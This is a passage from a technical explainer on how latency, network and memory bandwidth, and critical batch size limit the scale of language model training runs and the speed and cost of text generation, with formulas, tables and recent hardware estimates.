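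The table puts these results on a common scale by assuming that tokens grow as the square root of compute. For DeepSeek, it uses the direct fit against compute instead.

| Fit | Batch size it predicts | Power of tokens | Power of compute | Growth for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Critical | – | 0.17 | 3.2 times |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.8 times |
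| Bergsma and colleagues | Critical | 0.46 | 0.23 | 4.9 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical | 0.47 | 0.24 | 5.1 times |
| Schaipp | Optimal | 0.57 | 0.28 | 7.1 times |
| DeepSeek | Optimal | 0.69 | 0.33 | 9.6 times |

The two direct measurements of the critical batch size agree closely, so they are the best guide for now. The faster growth in the last two rows cannot continue indefinitely, because the optimal batch size can never exceed the critical one. Schaipp's fit for the optimal size overtakes Zhang and colleagues' fit for the critical size at about 10^16 tokens, so at least one of the two must be inaccurate by that point.

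For a run of 15 trillion tokens, the fit by Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens. Llama 3 405B used batches of 16 million tokens and DeepSeek-V3 up to 63 million, so the fit is at least plausible at the scale of real runs. Merrill and colleagues saw the critical size level off, which is harder to reconcile with steady growth. Their method may explain part of the levelling-off, because they count a large batch as too large if it needs more than 2 billion tokens to catch up.

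### Muon and other optimizers

All these fits come from runs with Adam or AdamW. Muon and other optimizers that update each weight matrix as a whole seem to lose less data efficiency at large batch sizes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on models of up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss, and the ratio of AdamW's token count to Muon's held steady or rose as batches grew.

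If AdamW needs twice as many tokens as Muon at every batch size, the two optimizers have the same critical batch size. Muon still needs only half as many sequential updates, because it trains on half the tokens at the same batch size. *Muon* (2025) reports a saving of about this size, with Muon reaching a given loss on 48–52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed.

Stronger evidence that optimizers can raise the limit itself comes from *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026). It introduces FOAM, a version of another matrix-based optimizer called SOAP, and tests it on GPT-2 small with 2.49 billion tokens:

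| Tokens per batch | Updates | Loss with AdamW | Loss with FOAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 4,750 | 3.370 | 3.309 |
| 1 million | 2,375 | 3.465 | 3.315 |
| 2 million | About 1,190 | 3.956 | 3.364 |

FOAM did slightly better with a quarter of the updates than AdamW did at its best. It also beat Muon at every batch size. However, the model is very small, and the results for the two larger batches come from one run each. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that SOAP and Muon also outperform AdamW in large-scale pre-training and work with significantly larger batches.

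In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), a 320-million-parameter model needed fewer tokens to reach its target loss with Muon than with AdamW, but the gap narrowed at the largest batches. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon probably allow somewhat larger batches than AdamW, but nobody has yet shown that they change how fast the critical batch size grows.

### The largest model that fits in three months

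Latency and batch size together limit how large a model a developer can train in a given time, however many GPUs there are. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the limit for a dense model with L = 100 blocks (layers with two multiplications each), a batch b of 4 million tokens, a delay t_L of 9 microseconds and a training time t of three months:

1. One update takes at least 4 × L × t_L, because each block has two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass that must happen in order. That is 3.6 milliseconds.
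2. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates.
3. At 4 million tokens each, those updates process 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
4. A common rule, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, is that a dense model makes the best use of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model therefore has 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
5. By the 6-FLOP rule, training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

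Written as a formula, the first four steps give:

largest number of parameters N = (b ÷ L) × t ÷ (80 × t_L)

The compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so it varies with the square of b/L. Doubling the batch doubles both the parameters and the tokens that fit, which quadruples the compute. With Llama 3's batch of 16 million tokens instead of 4 million, the limit would be 16 times as high, at about 4 × 10^32 FLOP.

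At the limit, the GPUs would be idle much of the time. An efficient pipeline schedule makes each update at least three times as long as the shortest possible one, so good utilisation is possible only up to a ninth of the limit, about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. In their model, bandwidth becomes a problem in much smaller runs, at around 10^28 FLOP. For comparison, a run of 2 × 10^31 FLOP in three months would need 1.8 billion Rubin GPUs even at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

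The derivation leaves out some delays. It assumes that attention runs in parallel with the block's other multiplications, but most models run one after the other, which roughly doubles the chain of sequential steps and cuts the limit to a quarter. The limit also depends on the number of tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B used over 200, and at 200 the same 8.8 × 10^15 tokens would train a model with a tenth of the parameters, so the limit on compute would also be a tenth as high. But training on more data raises the critical batch size, which can make up for this. Bergsma and colleagues found that with large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20, in both time and compute.

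### Shorter delays

Cutting the delay per operation tenfold, to 0.9 microseconds, would raise the limit a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that hardware like today's can go lower, because 0.9 microseconds is only several times as long as one read from GPU memory. Light travels about 180 metres through fibre in that time, so GPUs that share a layer would have to be close together.

Latency has improved slowly so far. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that it improved less than any other important measure of hardware performance from the V100 in 2017 to 2024. Real networks can also be slower than the 9-microsecond figure allows for. With 10 microseconds to add up results over NVLink and 4.5 for the multiplication on an A100, the limit would be about 9 × 10^30 FLOP.

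A developer could also train for longer. Six months instead of three would quadruple the limit, but Epoch AI notes that runs rarely last longer than that, because the hardware and methods go out of date.

### Shallower models and larger batches

Making a model wider adds arithmetic that GPUs can do in parallel, while making it deeper adds steps that must run in sequence. Doubling a layer's width quadruples its weights but adds no sequential steps. Width also does not seem to affect the critical batch size. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged a 151-million-parameter model to 604 million, the critical batch size was the same whether they doubled the width or quadrupled the depth.

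Less is known about how shallow a large model can be before its performance suffers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph looked at the models in the Chinchilla study and found that the number of layers grew as the 0.27 power of the parameter count:

layers ≈ 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27

The formula gives 120 layers for a 405-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3 405B has 126. But the formula describes the depths developers chose, and the Chinchilla study did not test whether other depths would have worked equally well.

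The limit depends heavily on whether batch size grows faster than depth. Since parameters grow as the square root of compute, depth grows as about the 0.135 power of compute. The table starts from 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and extends both under different assumptions about how they grow. The second row is Epoch AI's figure and the last is Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's. The third row applies the same formula to the batch growth that Zhang and colleagues measured, and the fourth applies it to a model of constant depth.

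| Batch size grows as | Depth grows as | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|
| The same power as depth | The same power as batch size | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Compute^0.17 | Compute^0.135 | 7 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Compute^0.235 | Compute^0.135 | 2 × 10^33 FLOP |
| Compute^0.17 | Constant | 2 × 10^35 FLOP |
| Compute^0.33 | Compute^0.135 | 3 × 10^36 FLOP |

Small differences in the exponents change the limit by up to five orders of magnitude, because each increase in the limit allows a larger batch, which raises the limit again. A run in the last row would use more energy than the world uses in a year, so latency would no longer matter in practice.

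The third row has the best experimental support, but it extrapolates far beyond the measurements. The run it describes would have a batch of about 800 million tokens and about 2,100 blocks. The largest run that Bergsma and colleagues describe trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on 30 tokens per parameter. That took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a trillionth of what the run in the third row would take.

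Mixture-of-experts models add another uncertainty. If they need as many tokens per parameter as dense models, their limit is lower in proportion to their sparsity, the ratio of total parameters to those used for each token. A model with a sparsity of 16 would need a batch four times as large to reach the same limit as a dense model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph guessed that the critical batch size grows as the square root of sparsity, which would exactly cancel this reduction, but they had no measurements to support the guess.

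## The argument that data movement limits training at about 10^28 FLOP

Bandwidth, latency and batch size each limit how many GPUs can usefully work on one model. In late 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these limits in one calculation. They estimated that a three-month training run could reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP before the GPUs began to spend much of their time waiting for data, and they expected developers to reach that size in about three years. If they are right, data movement could slow the growth of training runs before money or electricity does.

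### The premises

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify a language model to a stack of blocks with two large matrix multiplications each, because such multiplications do most of the arithmetic. They then assume the following:

1. The run lasts three months.
2. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute rises with the square of the parameter count.
3. The batch is about 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) and grows as the 1/6 power of compute. At 2 × 10^28 FLOP, it has reached 27 million tokens.
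4. The number of layers grows as about the 0.27 power of the parameter count, as it did in the Chinchilla study.
5. The hardware is servers of eight H100s on InfiniBand, a common type of cluster network, which gives each GPU 50 GB/s in each direction.
6. A run has reached its limit when its MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain by itself.

The last premise defines the limit as the point where a cluster has lost a fifth of its efficiency to data movement.

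The calculation also assumes that GPUs never break, that every expert in a mixture-of-experts model gets the same number of tokens, and that no GPU has to recompute activations. Breakdowns, uneven loads and recomputation slow real runs, so a real cluster would fall below 80% somewhat earlier than the calculation implies.

### How the formula follows

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph first derive the limit by hand, treating each eight-GPU server as one large GPU. Such a server performs about 4 × 10^15 multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second at 16 bits. They find the smallest pieces of work that keep a server busy, then count how many such pieces a training run contains.

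1. The network sets the smallest piece of the weights. Suppose a server holds a d-by-d piece of both matrices in a block. For each group of n tokens, it performs 6d²n MAC and receives about 8dn numbers from other servers. The network can keep up only if d is at least 4/3 × MAC per second ÷ numbers received per second, which is about 26,400.
2. Memory sets the smallest group of tokens. For every group, the server has to read and rewrite the running total of each weight's gradient. HBM can keep up only if n is at least 591.
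3. These minimums set the largest number of servers that can work efficiently:

   servers = parameters × batch ÷ (4 × blocks × d² × n)

   The 4 arises because each server holds two pieces of the weights, and because a pipeline with one block per stage needs about twice as many microbatches as blocks to stay full.
4. The servers have to finish the run in time. At 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 60 × parameters² MAC. Setting this equal to what the servers can do in the time available gives:

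   parameters = (batch ÷ blocks) × MAC per second × time ÷ (240 × d² × n)

With 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens, the largest model has about 13 trillion parameters. Training it on 250 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or three months on 2.5 million H100s running at full speed.

The limit exists because the number of pieces a training run can be efficiently divided into grows more slowly than the number of GPUs it needs. A run with 100 times the compute has ten times the parameters. If batch size and depth stay the same, it can be efficiently divided into only ten times as many pieces, but it needs 100 times as many GPUs to finish in three months.

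Substituting the expressions for d and n shows how strongly the limit depends on the hardware:

limit ∝ (batch ÷ blocks)² × time² × network bandwidth⁴ × memory bandwidth² ÷ arithmetic speed⁴

Doubling the network bandwidth raises the limit 16-fold, while doubling the arithmetic speed cuts it to a sixteenth. The formula gives a lower limit for H100 servers (2 × 10^28 FLOP) than for the older A100 servers (3 × 10^28 FLOP) because arithmetic became about three times as fast but network and memory bandwidth only doubled.

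The fourth powers also make the result imprecise. If the real network is 1.8 times as fast as assumed, the limit is ten times as high. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say the formula is accurate only to within an order of magnitude or two.

### What the simulations found

They then built a simulator that also models each GPU's caches, network delays and the different speeds inside and outside a server. For a run of a given size, it searches all combinations of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The table gives the run size at which utilisation falls below 80% of the single-GPU level. Except in the last row, batch size grows as the 1/6 power of compute.

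| Hardware | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 servers | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A100 servers | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100s, a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100s, NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| H100s, both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| H100s, a tenth of the latency and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |
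| H100 servers, DeepSeek's batch-size law | 3 × 10^33 | – |

For dense models, cutting latency to a tenth raises the limit fivefold and using NVLink everywhere raises it 20-fold, but doing both raises it 2,500-fold, because after either improvement alone, the other constraint soon limits training. After both improvements, even unlimited network bandwidth less than doubles the limit.

The last row keeps the hardware the same but lets batch size grow as the 0.33 power of compute instead of the 0.17 power. This change alone raises the limit by more than five orders of magnitude. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered such fast growth rather optimistic, and later measurements of the critical batch size support an exponent between 0.17 and 0.33.

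### Beyond the threshold

Training runs larger than 2 × 10^28 FLOP are still possible, but Epoch AI, where Erdil worked, wrote that they were "infeasible to do efficiently". Above this threshold, each extra GPU still helps, but less than the one before.

For a fixed model and batch, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs once bandwidth is the constraint. Ten times as many GPUs would then do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work per second. A developer could still do a larger run by buying more GPUs and paying more per FLOP. The only limit that more hardware cannot overcome is the latency limit, at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP under the same assumptions.

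### Racks in place of servers

The most outdated premise is the eight-GPU server. The formula can instead use a 72-GPU rack as its unit. The table applies it to a Blackwell rack whose network cards are no faster than those of an H100 server, and to a Vera Rubin rack, whose network cards are four times as fast per GPU. Batch size, depth and training time are unchanged, and all figures are for 16-bit numbers.

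| Unit | MAC per second | Smallest piece of the weights | Smallest group of tokens | Limit from bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 4 × 10^15 | 26,400 by 26,400 | 591 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 72 GB300s | 90 × 10^15 | 66,700 by 66,700 | 625 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 72 Rubins | 144 × 10^15 | 30,200 by 30,200 | 417 | 3 × 10^31 |

The limit rises with the square of the number of GPUs in a unit, so going from 8 to 72 should raise it 81-fold. Blackwell raises it only about 11-fold, because its arithmetic is 2.5 times as fast and the speed of its network cards has not increased in proportion. Rubin's network is fast enough to match its arithmetic, and the constraint moves to the NVLink connections inside the rack.

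The Rubin figure is too high, since latency would reduce utilisation first, at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The simulator also tends to give lower limits than the formula when several constraints are close together. For H100s with NVLink speed everywhere, it gave a limit of 4 × 10^29 FLOP, while the formula gives bandwidth and latency limits that are both above 10^30. A full simulation of Rubin racks would probably also give a limit below 3 × 10^30 FLOP, but still far above the original threshold.

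### Sparser models

Mixture-of-experts models could lower this limit. With a fixed batch size, greater sparsity reduces it proportionally, as it does the latency limit. DeepSeek-V3 has a sparsity of about 18, which would lower the limit for H100 servers from 2 × 10^28 to 10^27 FLOP.

The simulations avoid this drop by assuming that the critical batch size grows as the square root of sparsity, which was an untested guess. Later evidence suggests that it grows more slowly. If the critical batch size depends on the amount of data, as Zhang and colleagues found, a sparse model can use a larger batch only because it trains on more tokens. At a sparsity of 18, it would train on 4.2 times as many tokens as a dense model with the same compute, but its critical batch size would be only about twice as large, not 4.2 times as the simulations assume. The limit would then fall to about a fifth of the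 dense one, or lower still because smaller runs also have smaller critical batches.

Recent models also send each token to several experts, which requires much more traffic than sending it to one, as the simulations do. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say they left this case out to keep the analysis simple and optimistic.

A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), argues that the cost of pre-training depends mostly on active parameters, so adding total parameters does not raise it. This is fairly accurate for runs well below the threshold, where every expert still gets plenty of tokens, but it becomes less accurate as a developer spreads the same batch over more GPUs.

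### More tokens, and layers used twice

Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run. If batch size and depth stay fixed, training on 200 tokens per parameter would cut the limit from 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

The actual effect is probably much smaller, because more tokens allow a larger batch and a smaller model has fewer layers. If batch size grows with data as Zhang and colleagues measured, and depth follows the Chinchilla pattern, training on ten times as many tokens per parameter only halves the limit. The largest models also stay closer to the old rule than small ones. Llama 3 405B used just under 40 tokens per parameter, and Beam used 47, counting all its parameters as the formula does for sparse models.

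At the threshold, developers may not find enough text for even 20 tokens per parameter. A dense run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need 250 trillion tokens at that ratio. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a range from 100 trillion to a quadrillion.

Developers who ran short of text could repeat it, generate synthetic text, or train a larger model on fewer tokens. The last option would raise the limit, since fewer tokens mean fewer updates. Epoch AI dismissed it as a way around the data-movement limits because it gets less capability out of each FLOP. That drawback matters less to a developer who has run out of good text.

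Looping could also change a model's effective depth. A looped model sends each token through some of its layers more than once, which adds arithmetic and sequential steps without adding parameters. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as "lightly looped". If a model used every layer twice, the latency limit on its training compute would halve. Light looping would have a smaller effect, and even a factor of two is small next to the other uncertainties.

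### Longer runs and larger batches

A six-month run could reach 8 × 10^28 FLOP on H100 servers before utilisation dropped below the threshold. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but expects that this source of growth could end around 2027.

The premise about batch size matters more, and it was already conservative for models that existed when the argument appeared or came out soon after. For a run the size of Llama 3 405B, it gives a batch of about 9 million tokens, while Meta used 16 million. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives 26 million even with the allowance for sparsity, while DeepSeek used up to 63 million. Because the limit depends on the square of the batch size, using the larger batches would raise the limit about threefold and sixfold, respectively, provided they did not waste many tokens.

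Epoch AI itself made the most important re-estimate. Zhang and colleagues had published measurements of the critical batch size a few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their work. When Epoch AI put the new batch-size law into the simulator, still with servers of eight H100s, utilisation began to fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28.

This figure deserves more weight than the headline figure because it rests on measurements rather than on the theoretical argument behind the 1/6 power. But the measured runs used at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so applying the law at 3 × 10^30 FLOP extrapolates it by nine orders of magnitude. A dense run of that size would also need about 3 × 10^15 tokens, ten times the estimated stock of public text.

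The effects of these changes cannot be multiplied together, because once one constraint is removed, another sets the limit. Blackwell racks alone raise the limit to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and the measured batch-size law alone raises it to 3 × 10^30. Sparsity and extra tokens could lower the limit by a factor of about ten. For hardware now in use, a limit between 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP is more plausible than 2 × 10^28.

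### How close training runs have come

The estimate that training runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in "about three years" was too short even on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's own figures. Epoch AI put the largest known run at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the argument appeared, so runs would have to grow 400-fold. At the 4.2-fold annual growth the two authors used, that takes just over four years. The shorter estimate seems to come from rounding the gap to a factor of 100.

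GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, now appears to have had the largest training run with a public estimate. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a *New York Times* article in Italian translation, puts the run at nearly 10^27 operations. *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (Info Data, 2026) notes that the figures are based on estimates by Epoch AI. The previous record was Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

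The known hardware details fit this estimate. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in 72-GPU racks, and this was its first training run on that many. At 40% of their peak 16-bit throughput, 100,000 of these GPUs would take just under four months to perform 10^27 FLOP.

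GPT-6 Astra's training compute is therefore about a twentieth of the original threshold. The largest known training run has grown 20-fold in just under two years, in line with the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports since 2020. At 4.2 to 5 times a year, another 20-fold increase would take about two years, reaching the threshold in late 2028. OpenAI's training compute has grown more slowly. By Bhatia's figures, it rose less than 50-fold from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026, or about threefold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the threshold in 2029.

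Plans for new hardware are consistent with these dates. PC Gamer reports that 400,000 GPUs are due to come online for OpenAI's next models. If they are Blackwell GPUs, they could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. If the whole site trained one model for three months, it could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP.

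Any cluster used to attempt a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP will almost certainly be built from racks rather than eight-GPU servers, so a higher threshold will apply. No run has yet come close enough to test the prediction. GPT-6 Astra's training compute was about 1/200 of the limit that the formula gives for a dense model on Blackwell racks.

Some developers may be approaching the threshold slowly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of the 2018 paper on large batches, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's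 Shortform* (2026). In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

If McCandlish is right, a limit on the size of training runs has less effect on what models can do. A developer whose best models use 10^26 FLOP could increase compute about 100 times before reaching even the original threshold of about 10^28 FLOP.

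### What 10^30 FLOP would cost

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also interpreted their results more optimistically. If better networks let developers train efficiently at up to 10^30 FLOP, developers would run out of money before data movement limited them. A run of that size would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices of about $3.50 an hour for an H100.

The figure is reasonable, even generous. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would need about 280 billion hours to perform 10^30 FLOP, at a cost of just under $1 trillion. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the cost would be $2.4 trillion.

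The price has since fallen to about a quarter of that. The table uses the $3.57 an hour that Ibarra and colleagues calculate for owning and powering a Rubin GPU. Unlike a rental price, this excludes a cloud provider's profit, so it slightly exaggerates the fall. The last row assumes 20% of the 8-bit peak, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 achieved.

| GPU and utilisation | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
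| H100, 40% of 16-bit peak | $49 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| Rubin, 40% of 16-bit peak | $12 billion | $620 billion |
| Rubin, 20% of 8-bit peak | $6 billion | $280 billion |

The remark still holds for 10^30 FLOP, because even $280 billion is an enormous amount for one model and the run would occupy about 36 million Rubin GPUs for three months. But it never applied to the lower threshold. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would have been very expensive in 2024 but now costs less than many planned data centres, so a company that still trained on small servers with slow networks could afford a run large enough that data movement starts to leave its GPUs idle.

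## Why generating text is limited by memory bandwidth

Data movement is likely to limit training only in runs far larger than any so far, but it already limits text generation on a single GPU answering a single user. This is because the GPU does less work with each weight during generation before it has to fetch that weight from HBM again.

An H100 reads memory at 3.35 TB/s, so it needs 21 milliseconds to read the 70 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. In prefill, as in training, the chip uses one read of the weights for all the tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes 70 milliseconds at peak speed, more than three times as long as the read.

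In decode, every new token needs another 21-millisecond read from memory, so the user gets about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would not produce text any faster.

### Sharing each read among many requests

Operators make better use of the chip by batching. The GPU generates the next token for many users at once, and uses each weight for all of them before fetching the next. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token for a dense model with short texts:

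time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × requests ÷ FLOP/s)

The two times are equal when:

requests = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The model's size cancels out, and the answer is about 300 on an H100 with 8-bit weights. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, using Erdil's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million tokens |
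|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 48 | 48 | $11.60 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 48 | 480 | $1.16 |
| 100 | 21 ms | 48 | 4,800 | $0.12 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 48 | 14,300 | $0.04 |
| 600 | 42 ms | 24 | 14,300 | $0.04 |

Up to about 300 simultaneous requests, adding another costs almost nothing. Beyond that, additional requests slow down every user's output without lowering the cost per token. A Rubin GPU takes only 3.6 milliseconds per token, but it needs about 456 simultaneous requests to fully use its 8-bit arithmetic units.

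Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches, because the requests spread out over the experts. If s is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses, Erdil expects a batch of b requests to need this share of them:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

When each token uses 8 of 256 experts, one request uses 3% of them, 32 requests use 64% and 100 requests use 96%. With 100 requests, the GPUs read nearly the whole model, but each expert processes only about three tokens. As in training, the batch has to grow by the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, this raises it from 300 requests to about 5,400. A large provider can get that many requests at once, but a company running the model for its own staff probably can't.

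### The KV cache

The table leaves out the KV cache, which takes up memory and which the GPU has to read for every new token. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *HBF Sucks?*, give its size for standard attention:

bytes per request = 2 × tokens × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value, since the model stores both. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each, which gives the 0.33 MB per token mentioned earlier. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so after loading 70 GB of weights it has room for about 30,000 tokens of cache. If 300 users share that space, each gets only about 100 tokens. Operators spread a model over several GPUs partly to make room for the batch's cache.

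With long texts, reading the cache becomes the main cost. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters whose cache takes up about 360 KB per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the GPUs read 36 GB of cache for each token they generate. The weights take up 244 GB at 16 bits, so the caches take longer to read than the weights once a batch has more than about seven such requests. At $2 an hour per GPU, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

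Batching does not reduce this cost. Every user needs the same weights, but the keys and values come from each user's own text, so twice as many users means twice as much cache to read. Requests can share a cache only where their texts begin with exactly the same tokens, as when a company puts the same instructions before every question. For unrelated requests, the arithmetic intensity of attention in decode is at most:

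FLOP per byte = 2 × query heads per KV head ÷ bytes per number

Batch size does not appear in this formula, and Patel and Singh likewise conclude that attention during decoding stays memory-bound at any batch size. In Llama 3 70B, eight query heads share each KV head, which gives 8 FLOP per byte at 16-bit precision. An H100 needs 299 FLOP per byte to reach peak compute, so attention during decoding can use less than 3% of that peak.

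The cache can take up more memory than the weights, even for a very large model. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Efficient LLM Inference* that serving Llama 3 405B to 32 users with 64,000 tokens each takes 504 GB of cache, which is more than the model's weights take up at 8 bits.

### Tests with faster and slower chips

If decode is memory-bound, more bandwidth should speed it up and more FLOP/s should not. Reddi calculates that for Llama 3 8B on an A100, 10% more bandwidth shortens decode by 8.8%, while 10% more FLOP/s makes no difference. These are predictions from a model that uses the larger of compute time and memory time, so speeding up compute has no effect when memory time is larger.

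More detailed simulations give less extreme results. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) simulated a 176-billion-parameter model on modified H100s. Cutting the bandwidth by 40% made prefill take only 17% longer. Halving the compute made decode take 22% longer, even with a batch of 64 requests, far fewer than 300.

Researchers can slow down a GPU's processors while its memory keeps running at full speed. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, did this on an H200 with five models of about 4 billion parameters, lowering the clock from 1,980 to 780 MHz, a 61% cut. When the models generated about 1,000 tokens, throughput fell by about 1% or less at every batch size up to 32, except for one model that lost 4% at the largest batch. *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (2025) also found that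 clock speed had largely no effect on decode, in tests of five models at seven settings.

These measurements show that arithmetic was not the limit, but they are weaker evidence that bandwidth was. In the H200 tests with short outputs, the GPU was running a kernel less than half the time because the software launched kernels one by one, so slower kernels partly filled time when the GPU would have been idle. The result also did not hold for large batches with long outputs. With 16 or more requests and 16,000 output tokens, the models with ordinary attention needed about 1,590 MHz to keep the loss under 5%.

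### The price of speed

An operator can speed up decode by splitting the weights over more GPUs, so that each has less to read. But the GPUs then have to combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange adds latency. In a simplified version of his model, Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and about 1 microsecond per message, and gets:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√GPUs − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (GPUs × memory bandwidth)

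The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights on H100s. A single H100 could not actually hold the model.

| GPUs | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Adding GPUs beyond about 26 makes the model slower. In 2024, the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips served this model at about 150 tokens per second.

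At the top speed for short texts, network latency matters more than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* reports that a dense model's top speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of its parameter count, so doubling the bandwidth makes generation about 26% faster. Bandwidth matters more for long texts, where the caches dominate, and for the cost of serving at ordinary speeds.

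Davies and colleagues predict faster generation than Erdil, mainly because they assume lower latency. They calculate that 128 chips with 4 TB/s each could serve Llama 3 405B at 776 tokens per second, while Erdil's full model gives a maximum of 122 on H100s, even with speculative decoding. The higher figure assumes 1.5 microseconds per exchange, based on specialised chips. With 10 microseconds, closer to what NVIDIA's standard software takes, the same system would reach only about 220 tokens per second. *LIMINAL*, a revised version of their study, reports an average error of 7.6% against existing hardware, but this comparison does not test whether operators can get latency so low.

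Smaller batches also make generating text faster but more expensive per user. Each step is shorter because there are fewer caches to read and less data to exchange, but fewer users share the cost of reading the weights. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, used this in a 2026 lecture to explain "fast modes", in which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI generate text about 2.5 times as fast for about six times the price.

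If those prices reflect costs, the fast batch is 15 times smaller, since the GPUs cost the same per second however many tokens they produce. For the smaller batch to make each step 2.5 times as fast, reading the weights must take about 36% of an ordinary step, with caches and other work for each user taking the rest. The fast step would then be only 12% longer than the weight read alone, so paying more would buy little extra speed on the same hardware. These figures are only illustrative, because prices also include profit and providers may use other techniques. Pope's argument also implies that a slow mode would save little, because a larger batch doesn't reduce the arithmetic and cache reads that each request needs.

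### Smaller caches and shorter numbers

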